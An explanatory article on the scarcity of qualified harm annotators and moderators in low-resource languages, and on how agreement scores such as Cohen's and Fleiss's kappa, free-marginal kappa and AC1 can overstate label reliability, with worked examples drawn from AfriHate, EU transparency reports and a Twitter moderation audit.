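# Reliability of harm judgments when qualified annotators for a language are scarce

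## Who can judge harm in a language, and why are so few people available?

Harm annotation means reading posts or an AI system's answers and recording whether each one is hateful, abusive, dangerous, unsafe or none of these. Companies and researchers use some of these recorded judgments, called harm labels, to train classifiers, which are programs that sort posts automatically. They use others to test whether classifiers and chatbots work as they should. A mistake that runs through both sets of labels is hard to notice, because the classifier learns it and then scores well for repeating it.

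A project in English can choose among thousands of possible annotators, but in many other languages a handful of people do all the work. AfriHate, a dataset of hateful and abusive posts in African languages, relied on pools of three annotators. People in such small groups often know one another or come from the same university, region or side of a conflict, so their agreement may reflect their connections or background as much as the meaning of the post.

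### From a post to a label

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected all 375 million public tweets posted on Twitter (now X) on 21 September 2022, each about ten minutes after it appeared. They then drew representative samples in eight languages, including Arabic, totalling 540,000 tweets. Three trained native speakers independently read each sampled tweet, producing 1.6 million labels in all. They followed Twitter's hateful-conduct policy of the time, which separated attacks on protected groups from language that was merely crude. Each annotator recorded whether the tweet was hateful, whether the hate was violent, and which group it targeted.

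Suppose two of the three marked the insult as hateful and one did not. Most classifiers need a single answer, so somebody has to combine the labels, a step known as aggregation. The usual rule is a majority vote, which would record the insult as hateful and omit the third person's view.

Developers can use the finished labels to train a classifier or to test one. In training, they show the classifier each text with its label and adjust the classifier until its predictions match. In testing, they treat the labels as correct and compare the classifier's predictions with them. Tonneau and colleagues used their labels to test several classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model since superseded. No setting of any classifier gave both high precision (most flagged tweets are hateful) and high recall (most hateful tweets get flagged), and results were particularly poor for non-European languages.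 In both definitions, "hateful" means hateful according to the annotators. If a model flagged a tweet for a slur that all three annotators had missed, the test would count that as an error, so one cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model or the labels are weak.

Platforms use much the same process. X trains its models partly on cases its moderators have already decided, and its reviewers check a test sample item by item before a launch. Moderators are therefore annotators too. The process is the same when the item is a chatbot's answer to a dangerous request.

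The annotator pool is all the people who label items in one language for one project. Reliability is how consistently items would get the same labels if they were labelled again, by the same people or by others. Validity is how well the labels capture the harm they are meant to capture. Coverage is the range of harms, target groups, dialects and scripts in the labelled data.

Labels can be reliable without being valid. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, studied four languages for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit organisation. Tamil speakers told them that platforms left caste-based harassment online because policies written in the United States did not mention caste as a basis for attacks. Three careful annotators applying such a policy to a caste slur would all mark it as no violation, and would do so again a month later,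 so their labels would be perfectly reliable but still miss the harm.

### What an annotator needs besides fluency

An annotator first needs to know the relevant dialect, since Arabic and Quechua both vary widely. The same word can mean different things in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, yet Elswah and colleagues found Tunisian moderators reviewing posts from the Gulf. Quechua is a group of varieties, some very different from one another, and spelling varies even within one variety.

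Slang changes quickly. Sheng, a form of Kiswahili popular with young adults, constantly gains new words that a fluent speaker who left Nairobi ten years ago could easily miss. Users also invent codes to get past filters, such as a watermelon emoji for Palestine. Annotators learn these words and codes by spending time on the platforms, which a language degree can't replace.

Judging harm can also require political knowledge. One Indian social media company told the researchers that it would remove criticism of Periyar, a philosopher celebrated in South India, if the post was in Tamil, but would leave the same content up in another Indian language. Annotators need to know who Periyar is and what he means to Tamil readers to apply this rule.

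Knowing the guidelines is a separate skill, and it can conflict with the others. TikTok allowed posts about khat, a stimulant plant, from users in Kenya but banned the same posts from Tanzania, and moderators working under such regional rules often forgot which rule applied where. In the Quechua case, moderators worked from a policy that had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some harmful posts stayed up because the Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators could not find a rule the posts broke. They understood the insults but had little power to change the policy.

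Employers test for little of this when hiring. According to Elswah and colleagues, applicants for Kiswahili work had to pass an English test and an interview, and a policy employee who oversaw Tamil moderators said they all had to understand English. Job interviewers asked few questions, if any, about the region an applicant would cover. Training usually lasted two weeks, drew its examples mostly from the Western world, and ended with a dialect test and a policy test that moderators described as easy. These findings come from research interviews in an industry whose contracts discourage talking, so they are better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are.

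### Why millions of speakers yield few annotators

Of the four languages in the study, Maghrebi Arabic has about 100 million speakers, Kiswahili and Tamil about 80 million each, and Quechua about 10 million. Researchers still class all four as low-resource, meaning that good and varied training data for them is scarce.

Commercial demand explains much of the gap, because it determines whether the job exists. A policy lead at a US company described a "coverage model" to Elswah and colleagues, in which the team adapted enforcement to a language only during a crisis or when a government applied pressure. One major platform did not bring in moderators who spoke Indigenous languages until a few years ago, and the researchers could not establish who had handled Quechua posts before then.

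Academic projects face a different obstacle. They can recruit English annotators through crowdsourcing platforms, websites where strangers take on small paid tasks, but this works for other languages only if enough speakers have signed up and the site can pay them where they live. Otherwise, researchers recruit people they already have access to. In the four-language study they enlisted students and friends, and researchers working on Kiswahili repeatedly relied on students or AI tools. This gets the labels made, often at the volunteers' own expense, but it draws the annotators largely from one social circle.

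The work drives people away. Moderators reported that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, many of them violent, and risked losing income if they fell short. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves roughly 30 to 40 seconds per item. In some workplaces, time spent recovering from a disturbing post came out of the daily one-hour break. Recruitment advertisements for "customer service" or "data annotation" often gave no hint of what the job involved. At X, about a third of the moderators had been in their role for a year or less while the workforce was shrinking, which suggests that many people leave and take their knowledge of the guidelines with them.

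Hateful posts are also rare, which makes annotation slow. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that hate makes up 0.29% of all items on average across their eight languages. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain about 29 hateful ones. Having three people read each tweet takes 30,000 judgments, or thirty working days in total at the upper quota of 1,000 a day. A company can divide that work among a large English team, but in a language with only three annotators, each would have to read full-time for two weeks.

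Some qualified people have good reason to refuse the work. Labeling a post "incitement" is a political act if the post comes from a government, a militia or its supporters, and an annotator in a pool of three has little anonymity. It is hard to know how many people refuse for this reason, because datasets don't record refusals.

### What the European moderator counts show

The best public figures on the supply of people qualified to judge harm in a language come from the European Union. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation teams, including their linguistic expertise, at least every six months. The requirement covers moderators but not annotators hired only to label training data.

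TikTok and X have reported far fewer moderators than they did earlier, according to figures in Social Media Today. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in August 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. X reported 1,059 in its report on the second half of 2025, down from 2,294 in November 2023.

Totals do not show the figures for each language, however. The figures below for Meta, TikTok and YouTube come from reports on late 2024, compiled in the *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* by INACH, a network of organisations working against online hate. The column for X comes from the company's own table of primary languages, which covers April to September, probably of 2024.

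| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1 | none listed | none listed | none listed |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 | none listed |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 | none listed |
| Slovenian | 8 | 37 | 16 | none listed |
| Bulgarian | 55 | 38 | 22 | 1 |
| Italian | 427 | 290 | 175 | 1 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 | 69 |
| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 | 15 |
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 | 1,117 |

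X listed one more person with Latvian as a secondary language. Meta's four Latvian reviewers covered every kind of violation, not only hate, on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta's Spanish figure is high partly because the same staff also handle posts from outside the EU.

Zhong's *Twitter only has about a dozen people moderating half of Europe* reported in 2023 that X had two moderators for Italian and no more than two for several other EU languages. By spring 2024, X had dropped Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish, leaving seven languages, according to Euronews (2024). *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), by the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, a Danish government body, compared eight platforms that spring and found that only Facebook and Instagram had at least one moderator for each of the EU's 24 official languages. For Danish, TikTok had one moderator per 52,000 users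 and Facebook had one per 730,000.

All these counts should be read with caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports under a common EU template, for the second half of 2025, and found problems in the reports of all eight platforms it covered. A moderator who speaks three languages may appear three times. X reported more English-proficient moderators than it had moderators in total. Meta, which had listed 212 English reviewers a year earlier, now described its entire staff as proficient in English, presumably because it had changed how it counted. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they did. So the figure for a small language is better read as an upper limit on the number of people available than as a count of people working on it full time.

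### Moderators measured against the volume of posts

A raw count of moderators is also hard to interpret without knowing how much content there is to moderate. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, Tonneau and colleagues divided the number of moderators in each language by the volume of content in that language and expressed the result as a share of the English figure. They averaged the platforms' moderator counts over reports from 2023 and 2024. They measured volume using the same 375 million tweets from a single day and, for YouTube, a random sample of about 26,000 videos.

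Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic each had a smaller allocation of moderators than English on both platforms, averaging 55% of the English level on YouTube and 7.5% on X. According to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, X had 27 moderators per million daily posts in English and 7% of that rate in Spanish and Arabic, which works out at about two per million. Italian had about as many moderators on X as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts. About 16 million X users in the EU, 14% of the total, had no moderator for their national language.

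The English figure of 27 per million is only a baseline and may itself be far too low. The 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues comes closer to an absolute measure. It simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and people review the worst ones first. With the staffing that Twitter reported, this system would prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". German needed roughly 1,000 moderators to reach a high level of protection, and Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because of volume and partly because classifiers ranked Arabic hate less well. If poor labels are one reason for the weak classifier, a shortage of annotators today raises the number of moderators a platform will need later.

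### Small languages and badly served large ones

Annotators look scarce for both Maltese and Kiswahili, but for different reasons. Malta has roughly half a million inhabitants, so even a project that paid well and advertised widely would end up with Maltese annotators who had studied together or had friends in common. Kiswahili has some 80 million speakers, and the shortage there comes from hiring decisions that an employer could change within months. Elswah and colleagues found that outsourcing firms recruited in the country where they had an office, mainly to avoid visa problems. As a result, Kenyans did most of the moderation and very few Tanzanians took part, although Tanzania has more speakers.

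A rough test of whether qualified annotators are scarce or just not being recruited is to ask how many would come forward if the work were safe and decently paid. For Spanish posts on X, thousands would. A large language can split into several small pools when dialect matters, so the number for Quechua depends on the variety, and the number for Maghrebi Arabic depends on whether the posts need a Moroccan, Algerian or Tunisian reader. In a large but poorly served language, researchers who doubt their three annotators can pay three more from another city and compare the labels. In Maltese, the second three may well know the first three, so their judgments may not be independent.

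## What can an agreement score from three people show?

Projects with small annotator pools usually defend their labels with an agreement score, which compares how often the annotators gave the same label with how often they would have done so by chance. A high score is evidence that these annotators' labels are reliable. It is much weaker evidence of how other qualified speakers would label the posts, and it can't establish that the labels are valid. Even as a measure of reliability, the score depends heavily on the formula used and on how many of the posts were harmful.

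### What each formula counts as chance

All the scores start from observed agreement. With two annotators, this is the share of posts to which both gave the same label. With more, it is the share of matching pairs among the annotators who labelled each post, averaged over the posts. Three people form three pairs, so a unanimous post counts as 1, a two-against-one split as 1/3, and a post with three different labels as 0.

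Two people who labelled posts by tossing coins would also agree on some of them. The common scores all correct for this in the same way:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scores differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. In the table, p is the share of all labels that fall in a category, k is the number of categories, and each sum runs over the categories.

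| Score | Chance agreement | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa (two annotators) | sum of p(first annotator) × p(second annotator) | Each person guesses, but keeps their own habits, such as marking 7% of posts harmful |
| Fleiss's kappa (any number) | sum of p² | Everyone guesses with the group's average habits |
| Krippendorff's alpha (any number) | sum of n(n − 1) / N(N − 1), with n labels in the category and N in total | Someone shuffles all the labels given and draws two |
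| Randolph's free-marginal kappa (any number) | 1/k | Everyone picks each category equally often |
| Gwet's AC1 (any number) | sum of p(1 − p) / (k − 1) | People guess only on hard posts, and an even spread of labels is the sign of guessing |

Textbooks usually define alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which for simple categories is equivalent to calculating it from agreement. On a large dataset with no gaps, alpha nearly equals Fleiss's kappa, but it can also handle posts that some annotators skipped and ordered categories such as mild and severe.

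### The same 94% when harm is rare and when it is common

Suppose two people label 100 posts. Both mark the same 4 posts harmful and the same 90 harmless. Of the other 6, the first person alone marks 3 harmful, and the second person alone marks the other 3. Observed agreement is 94%.

Each person marked 7 posts harmful and 93 harmless, so Cohen's chance agreement is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.54. Free-marginal kappa sets chance agreement at 0.5 because there are two categories, which gives (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.13, which gives (0.94 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.93.

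In a second set of 100 posts, the two people agree that 47 are harmful and 47 are harmless, and again disagree on 6. Agreement is still 94%, but every formula now puts chance agreement at about one half, and every score is 0.88. Cohen's kappa has risen from 0.54 to 0.88 only because harmful posts are more common. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, where prevalence is the share of items that are harmful.

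The low kappa reflects a real problem in the first set, though critics of kappa see it as a fault in the formula. Free-marginal kappa and AC1 are two popular remedies. In the first set, at least one person marked 10 posts harmful, but both marked only 4 of those harmful. In the second set, they agreed on 47 out of 53. Anyone who wants to know whether annotators recognise the same harm has more reason to worry about the first set, despite its 94% agreement.

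In a third case, the first annotator reads all 100 posts and marks 7 harmful, while the second marks every post harmless without reading any of them.

| Score | Harm rare | Harm common | One annotator reads nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.54 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.54 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
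| Free-marginal kappa | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Because harm is rare in any random sample of posts, free-marginal kappa and AC1 barely change when one of the two annotators stops judging the posts and clicks "harmless" on all of them. Annotators under time pressure have a strong incentive to do this, so failing to detect it seems a worse flaw for harm labels than kappa's sensitivity to prevalence.

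When computed on the same labels, free-marginal kappa is never lower than Fleiss's kappa, and AC1 is never lower than free-marginal kappa, which explains the ordering in the first column. All three are equal when the labels are spread evenly over the categories. A project can therefore raise its score by changing the formula, and a reader can't compare two projects' scores without knowing which formula each one used.

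Real data show the same effect. In their audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues asked the same annotators to mark scams and adult content as well as hate. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both scams and adult content, but Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.71 across the eight languages for adult content and only 0.25 for scams. With two categories, 97% agreement would give a free-marginal kappa of at least 0.94, so the scam labels would have looked excellent on that measure. Part of the gap between scams and adult content is explained by rarity, as the random samples for the eight languages contained 147 scams and 1,269 tweets with adult content. The researchers say scams are also harder to label consistently, and kappa alone can't separate the two explanations.

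Kappa also has a weakness when harm is rare, because it then depends on very few posts. If both annotators had marked two of the six disputed posts harmful, observed agreement would have risen only from 94% to 96%, but Cohen's kappa would have risen from 0.54 to 0.73. The counts behind the score (here, both annotators marked 4 posts harmful out of the 10 that at least one did) are more informative than any of the formulas and take one line to print.

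### How high is high enough?

Projects often set a minimum agreement score. *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024) used three native speakers each for Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa and accepted 60% or more. *SGHateCheck* (2024), a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers in the languages of Singapore, accepted a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.667, and all its languages scored above that.

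Prevalence alone can move kappa from 0.54 to 0.88, so a fixed threshold is hard to defend. The score also depends on whether ambiguous sentences are removed before it is calculated. *SGHateCheck* excluded them, including those with no majority label, before calculating alpha on the rest. Tamil had only two annotators per sentence, so any disagreement left a sentence without a majority, and removing those sentences removed the cases that would have lowered the score. That's reasonable for building a clean set of test sentences, but the resulting alpha describes only the sentences that were kept, not how often Tamil speakers agree about hate.

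The adjectives used to describe the scores are no more consistent. Many papers cite a 1977 scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cite it in describing a kappa of 0.46 on an English hate-speech dataset as moderate. Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, cite the same scale but label everything from 0.40 to 0.60 "fair" in their table. It is safer to ignore the adjective and look at the number, the formula and the label counts.

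### More posts or more people

Any agreement score is an estimate, and it is uncertain both because the project labelled only some of the available posts and because it hired only some of the people who could have labelled them.

Labelling more posts reduces the first uncertainty. A rough standard error for Cohen's kappa is √(observed × (1 − observed) / number of posts) / (1 − chance). In the example with rare harm, this is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 100) / 0.13, or about 0.18. With 100 posts, the 95% interval around 0.54 therefore runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.90, which is too wide to be much use. With 10,000 posts and the same proportions, the interval shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.57.

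However, the narrow interval only shows how consistently these two people would agree on further posts of the same kind, and it gives no information about a third person. Suppose qualified speakers of a language mark 7% of posts harmful on average, but differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The average of three people chosen at random then has a standard error of at least 3/√3, or 1.7 points. Even labelling a million posts would not reduce it below that minimum, but hiring nine people would lower the minimum to 1 point.

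Three annotators can also agree unanimously because they all miss the same harm. Suppose a quarter of qualified speakers recognise a certain phrase as a slur and the rest do not. If a project picks three speakers at random, the chance that none of them recognises the slur is 0.75³, or 42%. Those three would mark the phrase harmless every time, with perfect agreement, however many posts they labelled. With eleven annotators, the chance of missing the slur falls to 4%. Both calculations assume random selection. A shared error is more likely if the annotators come from one circle of friends or colleagues.

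With three annotators, agreement can be compared across pairs. In *HausaHate* (Vargas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024), three Nigerian specialists in language technology, all native Hausa speakers with doctorates, labeled 2,000 Facebook comments as offensive or not. Cohen's kappa was 0.81, 0.82 and 0.75 for the three pairs, with a reported average of 0.79. If only the third pair had labeled the comments, the paper would have reported 0.75. Reporting all three scores requires no extra annotation and gives some idea of how far the result depends on who the annotators were, although three overlapping pairs are a poor guide to how a fourth annotator would have labeled the comments.

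Tonneau and colleagues had five trios label English-language tweets under the same written rules. One trio labeled a general English sample, and one each labeled samples for India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Fleiss's kappa was 0.42 for the general sample, 0.51 for Kenya, 0.53 for Nigeria, 0.63 for India and 0.64 for the United States. Each trio read different tweets, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the annotators and how much from the tweets. Still, the range is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single trio's score for a language.

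A small pool also limits what we can learn from disagreement. Belay and colleagues developed a method that groups annotators by how often they agree, to find out whether dissenters share a point of view. When the same three people label every post, each person becomes a group of one. A lone dissenter among them might be careless or hold a view shared by a third of the population.

### AfriHate's fifteen pools

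The AfriHate dataset shows these problems together because it reports annotator pools and agreement scores for each language. *AFRIHATE* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) covers 90,437 tweets in 15 languages, posted between 2012 and 2023. No annotators were available on crowdsourcing platforms, so the researchers recruited and trained native speakers. They also recruited one native speaker per language as a "language lead" to control label quality. Three or four annotators marked each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided the label.

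Searching for hateful and abusive keywords turned up few hateful tweets, partly because keywords change meaning from place to place. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it in Hausa returns many harmless tweets. For eight languages, the researchers therefore added a pre-selection step, in which annotators went through a separate pool of tweets and picked out those that looked hateful or abusive. Several annotators then labelled those tweets.

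The table lists the annotator pool for each language and the free-marginal kappa that AfriHate reports. The last column gives the Cohen's kappas that Belay and colleagues calculated for 12 of the languages from the individual labels Muhammad and colleagues released.

| Language | Annotators in total | Annotators per tweet | Pre-selection | Free-marginal kappa | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
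| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 3 | yes | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| isiZulu | 3 | 3 | yes | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Hausa | 3 | 3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Twi | 3 | 3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 3 | yes | 0.65 | not given |
| isiXhosa | 3 | 3 | yes | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 3 | 3 | yes | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Yorùbá | 4 | 4 | no | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Kiswahili | 5 | 3 | no | 0.55 | not given |
| Igbo | 6 | 3 | yes | 0.80 | 0.73 |
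| Algerian Arabic | 7 | 3 | no | 0.68 | not given |
| Somali | 7 | 4 | no | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 4 | no | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Oromo | 9 | 4 | no | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Amharic | 11 | 4 | no | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In seven of the 15 languages, the same three people labelled every tweet. Agreement scores in those languages average 0.71, against 0.61 in the rest, and across all 15 the correlation between pool size and free-marginal kappa is about −0.45. Belay and colleagues also observe that agreement tends to fall as pools grow, citing Somali, Tigrinya, Oromo and Amharic. Small pools may agree more because their members think alike, but the correlation alone does not establish this.

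The AfriHate figures don't support that conclusion. All seven three-person pools also had the pre-selection step, which Belay and colleagues do not mention. Every tweet that passes pre-selection has already struck someone as hateful or abusive, so the annotators are likely to see a larger share of obvious cases, which are easier to agree on. Muhammad and colleagues suggest this as the reason for the high scores in Hausa and isiZulu. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, they suggest the reason is that native speakers collected the tweets by hand and looked only for potentially abusive ones.

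Igbo is a useful exception because it had six annotators as well as the pre-selection step. Its score of 0.80 is the third highest of the 15, although it should be lower if small pools were the cause of high agreement. Among the seven languages without pre-selection, whose pools range from four to eleven people, pool size and kappa are almost uncorrelated (about −0.05). In the four languages that Belay and colleagues cite, Cohen's kappa rises with pool size, from 0.36 with seven people to 0.60 with eleven. Seven languages are far too few to show that pool size has no effect, and pre-selection can't fully explain high agreement either, since isiXhosa and Moroccan Arabic had it and still scored only 0.62 and 0.61. The table can't separate the two causes, which would require two pools of different sizes to label the same tweets.

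Pre-selection also casts doubt on whether the labels are independent. Where tweets were pre-selected, the pre-selector's choice counted as a fourth label alongside the three later ones. In a language with only three annotators, one of them presumably supplied two of the four labels for the same tweet, unless the pre-selectors came from outside the listed pool.

The choice of formula can change an agreement score considerably, as the Twi tweets in AfriHate show. All three annotators agreed on 75% of these tweets. If they split two against one on the rest, average pairwise agreement was 0.75 + 0.25/3, or about 0.84. Free-marginal kappa sets chance agreement at one third because there are three categories, and (0.84 − 0.33) / 0.67 gives roughly the 0.75 that AfriHate reports. But 84% of the Twi tweets ended up as abusive and under 5% as neutral, so two people who assigned labels at about those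 rates without reading would still agree about 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa uses this higher figure for chance agreement and drops to 0.48. In Kinyarwanda, 49% of the tweets were neutral and the rest divided almost evenly between hateful and abusive, so the two formulas use similar figures for chance agreement and give similar scores, 0.81 and 0.79.

So Twi would pass a threshold of 0.60 or 0.667 on free-marginal kappa but fail both on Cohen's kappa. Of the 12 languages with both figures, ten reach 0.60 on free-marginal kappa but only six do on Cohen's, where Amharic narrowly misses. In an earlier version of the AfriHate paper, Muhammad and colleagues explained that they chose free-marginal kappa because it suits tasks with several annotators. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also suit such tasks, and they would have revealed the lopsided labels in Twi.

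The last two columns need some caution. For Moroccan Arabic, Yorùbá and Tigrinya, Cohen's kappa is higher than free-marginal kappa, which would be very unlikely if both papers had used identical labels. The Hausa datasets also differ, with 8,172 tweets in one paper and 6,644 in the other. For Twi and Kinyarwanda, the two papers' datasets match to within a couple of tweets, so the contrast between those languages is more reliable.

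*HausaHate* provides only a weak check on AfriHate's Hausa score. It also had three annotators and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.65 for Hausa in AfriHate. But its annotators chose between two labels instead of three, worked on Facebook comments instead of tweets, and could open the original post to see what a comment was replying to. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The two projects are also not fully independent, because three researchers are authors of both papers.

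An agreement score from a larger pool of annotators can be better evidence even when it is lower. Kinyarwanda's 0.81 comes from three annotators, who form only three pairs, while Amharic's 0.63 comes from eleven, who form up to 55. The Amharic score is therefore a much better guide to how much a newly hired annotator in that language would agree with the others.

### One score for several languages

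Some multilingual projects report a single agreement score for all their languages. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built test sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, had three native speakers check each one, and reported a Fleiss's kappa of 0.85. Agreement should be high here because the researchers wrote the sentences to be clearly hateful or clearly not. But 0.85 could mean that all four languages scored about 0.85, or that three scored 0.95 and one scored 0.55. A developer who needs a classifier for one of these languages can't tell from the combined score how well the annotators agreed in that language.

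In an average weighted by number of posts, the language with the most posts has the most influence on the agreement score. If 9,000 English posts have a kappa of 0.80 and 1,000 posts in another language have a kappa of 0.30, the weighted average is 0.75. The second language's labels could be close to worthless without lowering the average much.

Calculating one kappa from all the labels at once can be even more misleading than averaging. The earlier pair of annotators agreed on 4 harmful posts and 90 harmless ones and split on 6, which gave a kappa of 0.54. In a second language where nearly everything is harmful, a pair might agree on 90 harmful posts and 4 harmless ones and split on 6, which also gives 0.54. Pooling the 200 posts gives 94 agreed harmful posts and 94 agreed harmless ones. Observed agreement is still 94%, but chance agreement falls to one half, so the pooled kappa is 0.88,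 far above the score for either language. Languages in a real dataset can differ widely in how much of their content is harmful. In AfriHate, under 5% of the Twi tweets are neutral, compared with 60% of the Hausa ones.

Usman and colleagues reported agreement more fully than most. They gave a "global" Fleiss's kappa of 0.821 for hateful and non-hateful tweets in English, Spanish and Urdu, but also the separate figures of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.80, so readers can see that agreement was similar in each language. They also had all three groups of annotators label 510 tweets in English translation and found a kappa of 0.79 across the groups. This is some evidence that the groups applied a common standard to English text, but it doesn't show whether they would agree about an Urdu insult that loses its force in translation.

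A pooled agreement score can hide differences between languages. In the Twitter audit, the overall Fleiss's kappa for hateful, offensive and neutral tweets was 0.50, but it was 0.65 for Turkish, 0.62 for German, 0.38 for Portuguese and 0.36 for Spanish. AfriHate's 15 scores average 0.66, but the score for both Somali and Tigrinya is 0.46, so the average doesn't help someone building a classifier for either language.

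## What changes when the annotators come from the same social circle?

AfriHate's scores cannot show whether small pools of annotators agree because their members think alike. It helps to first work out how thinking alike would affect the labels, then look for those effects where different pools labelled the same texts.

Annotators who share a background, institution, region or network form a social cluster, and they tend to make the same errors. Recruiters create these clusters without meaning to. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual dataset of toxic comments, all three Turkish annotators were bachelor's students of artificial intelligence, and the three Arabic annotators studied artificial intelligence or computer science. Members of a cluster can still have different experiences. One of the Turkish students reported extensive experience of being targeted by toxic language, while the other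 two reported none. English projects can more easily recruit annotators from different backgrounds. For *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day, an American, a Nigerian and a German labelled the English tweets.

### How a shared mistake raises the agreement score

Suppose three annotators each label 80% of posts correctly, and half the posts are harmful. If they make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 68% of posts, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36. The majority is right on 89.6% of posts, because all three annotators are right on 51.2% and exactly two are right on 38.4%.

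Now suppose that all three annotators follow one shared judgment on half the posts, which is right 80% of the time, and still judge independently on the other half. They may have picked up the same view of a politician from the same lecturers, or agreed on an answer over lunch. Each annotator is as accurate as before, but any two of them now agree on 84% of posts, and the majority is right less often.

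| | Independent errors | Shared judgment on half the posts | Shared judgment on all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pairs agree | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% |
| Posts with a unanimous label | 52% | 76% | 100% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.7% | 20% |

A project that required a score above 0.667, the threshold in *SGHateCheck*, would reject the labels in the first column and accept the worse ones in the second. The last row shows what happens if a project keeps only unanimous labels. With independent annotators, few of those labels are wrong, but with a cluster, about one in seven is.

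Kappa alone doesn't show whether annotators agree because they come from the same social circle or because they are very accurate. Three independent annotators who were each right on 91% of posts would also produce a kappa of 0.68, and their majority would be wrong on 2% of posts. A majority that is wrong on 15% of posts can have the same kappa.

A theorem in *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024), a paper about using language models to review research, generalizes this point. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the theorem uses their agreement to set an upper limit on their average accuracy, but no lower limit. The upper limit is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs, counting each person's agreement with themselves as 1. For three people whose pairs agree on 68% of posts, the limit is √((3 + 6 × 0.68) / 9), or 89%, and at 84% agreement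 it is 95%. So the shared judgment raised the limit by six percentage points while actual accuracy stayed at 80%.

### How many independent people is a cluster worth?

The effective number of annotators expresses the loss as a single figure. It is the number of independent people whose average label would be as precise as the average from the actual pool:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of annotators and r is the correlation between two annotators' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each person's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. When the errors are correlated, each one also moves with the other n − 1, so the variance grows to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The effective number is the number of independent people whose average error would have that same variance.

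In the example, two annotators are both wrong on 12% of posts, compared with 4% if they erred independently. The correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, so the three annotators are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | Three annotators count as | Ten count as | No number can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
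| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Hiring more people from the same circle soon stops helping, and even a hundred would count as fewer than two independent annotators. Replacing one of the three with an equally accurate outsider, whose errors are unrelated to the others', cuts the average correlation between errors from 0.5 to 0.17 and raises the effective number to 2.25.

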